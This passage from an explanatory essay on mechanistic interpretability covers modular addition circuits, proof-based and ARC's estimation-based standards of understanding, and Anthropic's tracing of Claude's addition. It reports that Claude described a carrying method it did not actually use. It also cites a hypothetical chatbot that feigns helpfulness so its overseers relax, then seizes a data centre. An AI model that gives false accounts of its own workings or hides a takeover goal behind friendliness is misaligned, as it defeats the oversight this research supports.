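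The score is highest at 2, so the answer is 2. The network can calculate every score from the cosine and sine it already has, so it never needs the number 7 itself.

One circle is hardly enough to distinguish 113 numbers. If consecutive numbers were next to each other on it, the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2.

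There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A formula that adds up the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair). Replacing the network's scores with the formula's even reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else from the scores made it better.

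Someone who knows this method can derive the network's answer to any sum by following the same steps, and can work out the effect of removing a circle. The method also shows that the network learnt to add gradually, although its answers alone would suggest a sudden change. For thousands of rounds of training, it got the pairs it had seen right and most others wrong, then improved abruptly, which researchers call "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had been taking over since about round 1,400, some 8,000 rounds before the improvement began. The abrupt improvement came when the network lost the answers it had memorised.

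*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a quite different kind of network, a diffusion model, which is a type of image generator. The model adds numbers it receives as pictures.

### The same answers by another method

Neural networks can do modular addition in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks that had both learnt to add on a 59-number clock and both placed the numbers on circles, but then used different methods. The first had normal attention, the part of a transformer that varies how much it draws on each input. It added the angles as described above, a method they call the Clock. The second, whose attention they had fixed in advance, used a method they call the Pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers, inside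 the circle, and finds which slice that point falls in. This works because all pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre.

If *w* is the angle between one number and the next, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On the five-number clock, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both make 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 both times. The Pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart and their halfway point is nearer the centre, where the slices are narrow. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

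The second network does well because it has several circles, and two numbers that are almost opposite on one are usually closer together on another. When the researchers left it with one circle, it got only 33% of the sums right, compared with 91% with three. The first network got every sum right with three circles.

Someone who thought the second network used the Clock would still predict its answers correctly and be right about the circles. Her mistake would show only in the scores, or when somebody removed a circle. She is like the man who thinks meshed gears turn the same way and still predicts the third gear's direction correctly, except that she knows more of the parts. So a derivation can start from a network's real parts and reach the right answer but get the steps in between wrong. Finding a method in one network also doesn't show which method a similar one uses. Zhong and colleagues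 could switch networks between the two methods with small changes to their set-up, and some networks used several imperfect copies of the Pizza at once, or something more complicated.

### Shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using what someone can prove about a network, and the length of the proof, to measure how much of its behaviour they can derive. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each.

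The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it amounts to writing out a lookup table and requires no understanding of how the network works.

A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. With the inputs 12, 40, 38 and 7, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38, and about 92% of the total. The copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers, and this matters only if all four inputs are below about 7, which happens in one of every 7,000 sets of inputs.

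| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The network's division into parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how the parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose ten parts of a network each introduce an error of 0.1, some upwards and some downwards. If the errors are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3. But a proof that doesn't establish how they are related has to allow for a total as large as 1. Gross and colleagues consider such errors, with no discernible structure, a key obstacle to short proofs.

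This standard has some advantages over scoring a neuron's description by how well it predicts activations. A guarantee about accuracy covers rare inputs as well as common ones. The standard also answers the objection that a network's own weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it, because someone who has only the weights has to use the longest proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that researchers can use the test on any causal explanation of a network, however they found it, and that the test rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

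But the test seems too strict a measure of a person's understanding. Someone who knows that the network attends to the largest number and copies that number understands the network rather well, even if she can't rule out an unlucky combination of small errors.

### Estimating without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mainly theoretical work on AI safety, seeks estimates instead of proofs. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's aim of working out the average from the weights instead, at least as accurately and in about the same computing time. ARC conjectures that this is possible for every network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

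The practical reason is that ARC wants to know how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. If that happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs, random tests will almost certainly never find it. But suppose it happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can use a few million inputs in all to estimate the three chances separately, then multiply them.

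ARC requires its estimates to be "mechanistic". The term has no exact definition, but ARC explains it with the rule that an estimate must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs (2²⁰), and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. We then try 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Someone who relies on samples would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 exceptions and keeps the original estimate of 0 for the other inputs.

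That answer seems unreasonable, because a hundred ones in a row are excellent evidence. ARC replies that such a pattern must have a reason, and that the estimate should rise when someone supplies it. This would be a foolish rule for forming beliefs, but it makes sense as a test of understanding. The engineer who fitted a formula to records of three-gear trains would fail the test, while Piet could pass.

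An obvious way to cheat is to give the average itself as the "explanation". An examiner has the same problem with Nora. ARC's solution is to ask a random question from a very large set and to keep the explanation too short to list all the answers.

In 2026 the group reported its clearest success, in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks in which each layer feeds the next. A single neuron shows how the method begins. Suppose its inputs vary at random around 0, following the normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The neuron multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, adds them, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so

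average output = 5 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 1.99

We can calculate this without running the neuron once, whereas an average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3. Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer exactly normally distributed. ARC's method keeps an approximate description of how the activations vary together and works out how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the calculations. It often still takes longer to run, because ARC hasn't tried hard to make the program fast. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on the method.

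However, these networks have random weights and haven't learnt anything. In a trained network, particular combinations of neurons may matter a great deal, and the method would miss them. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, illustrates the difficulty. The largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 adjustable numbers, including its weights. They have not fully understood one with 432, despite a lot of work.

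Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered how a network with over 200,000 weights adds on a circle. They ran the network on every pair of numbers and fitted their formula to the scores. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas and left the other 79 as they were. ARC differs mainly in what it counts as full understanding. For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its loss mechanistically, so fitting a formula to its outputs wouldn't be enough. ARC's standard is better for someone who needs to rule out rare disasters, but the circle explanation seems to be enough for someone who wants to know how the network adds.

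ARC also differs from most researchers about who should do the deriving. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". ARC thinks an explanation of a large network might be as big and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, so a program would have to read it. If this worked, the program would have a method for deriving the network's behaviour from its parts, as the mastery account requires. The people who ran the program would be more like the engineer who gets correct answers from a formula. They might learn that a model would do something terrible once in a billion conversations without knowing why.

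### Stating a method and using one

So far, researchers have only been able to trace how large models produce particular answers. In 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route in the model estimates the sum while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

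When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the one, then add the tens. But they found no sign that it had used this method. Claude had probably learnt to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while it learnt to add through training that made its answers correct more often.

So stating a method correctly is poor evidence of using it. People can also have one ability without the other, like the burglar who can pick a lock but can't say anything about its pins. Claude may still understand addition, since it gets the sum right and can describe a procedure that works. Its answer is a good explanation of addition but a false explanation of how Claude itself works.

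Anthropic's tracing was also far from a complete derivation. It relied on a simplified stand-in for the model, and the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One way to judge an explanation is by what it lets its reader do. The forum post *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding* distinguishes knowing how to carry out a strategy from knowing why it works. Someone can know that tightrope walkers keep their centre of gravity above the rope and still be unable to walk a tightrope. On this view, a good procedural explanation lets the reader solve a wide range of new problems in the same way as the person who gave it. The post recommends testing explanations of an AI's strategies by whether readers can do this, because nobody can directly check the AI's reasons for using those strategies.

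A test of whether someone adds "in the same way" as Claude has to compare mistakes as well as correct answers. A reader who followed Claude's explanation would get every new sum right, and so would pass a test that counted only correct answers. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95. Someone using Claude's two routes could get 85 or 105, depending on whether they estimated the size too low or too high.

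The post also argues that a detailed enough procedural explanation will generally include the causal one. Its example is a chatbot that is friendly and helpful so that its overseers will relax and it can seize control of a data centre. "Be friendly and helpful" describes what the chatbot does nearly all the time, but an explanation that covered every situation would have to add the most important fact about it, which is that it attempts a takeover if it ever gets certain permissions. Still, a reader could learn both rules and take them for unrelated habits, without seeing that the friendliness was a means to the takeover.

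### Where the research stands in late 2026

Nobody can yet derive much about the largest models. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the example that anyone can test GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the percentage it will get right by analysing how the model works. Mathematicians and physicists can nearly always eventually explain a surprising result from a calculation or a simulation, and Christiano thinks it very likely that neural networks also have such explanations. He puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks at below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

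Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the field also needs clearer rules for deciding what its findings prove, and they draw such rules partly from neuroscience. They separate the information in a network from the information it uses. They also point out that disabling a part may change the output without showing what the part does. For example, when scientists briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The immediate effect therefore comes partly from the shock to other regions, and isn't a reliable guide to what the silenced region does. Parts of a neural network can also compensate when researchers disable another part.

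Someone who knows what each part does still has to find out how the parts depend on one another and what stays the same in other networks. Work on modular addition has gone unusually far in answering these questions. Nanda and colleagues found the circles, showed that the network needs them, and worked out how it combines them into an answer. Zhong and colleagues then showed that the circles appear in both of their networks but the next step differs. Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may answer only some of these questions, which makes it more important to say which ones it has answered.

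A different approach is to derive how networks *learn*. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging. It would start from a network's architecture, its data, its task and the rule for adjusting its weights. Researchers can inspect all of these, so Simon and colleagues think the difficulty lies in their complicated interactions. They mainly want to predict overall quantities, such as how well a network will perform after training. They hope their theory will be the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Physicists can derive the pressure of a gas without following any particular molecule. Similarly, someone might understand why larger networks make fewer errors without knowing why Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes.

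Companies that build these models often urgently need to know how a model will behave in particular new situations. For example, training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend might change its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts. Someone who could derive the model's behaviour from its weights could predict which contexts those would be, but for now the surest way to find out is to test the model in different contexts.
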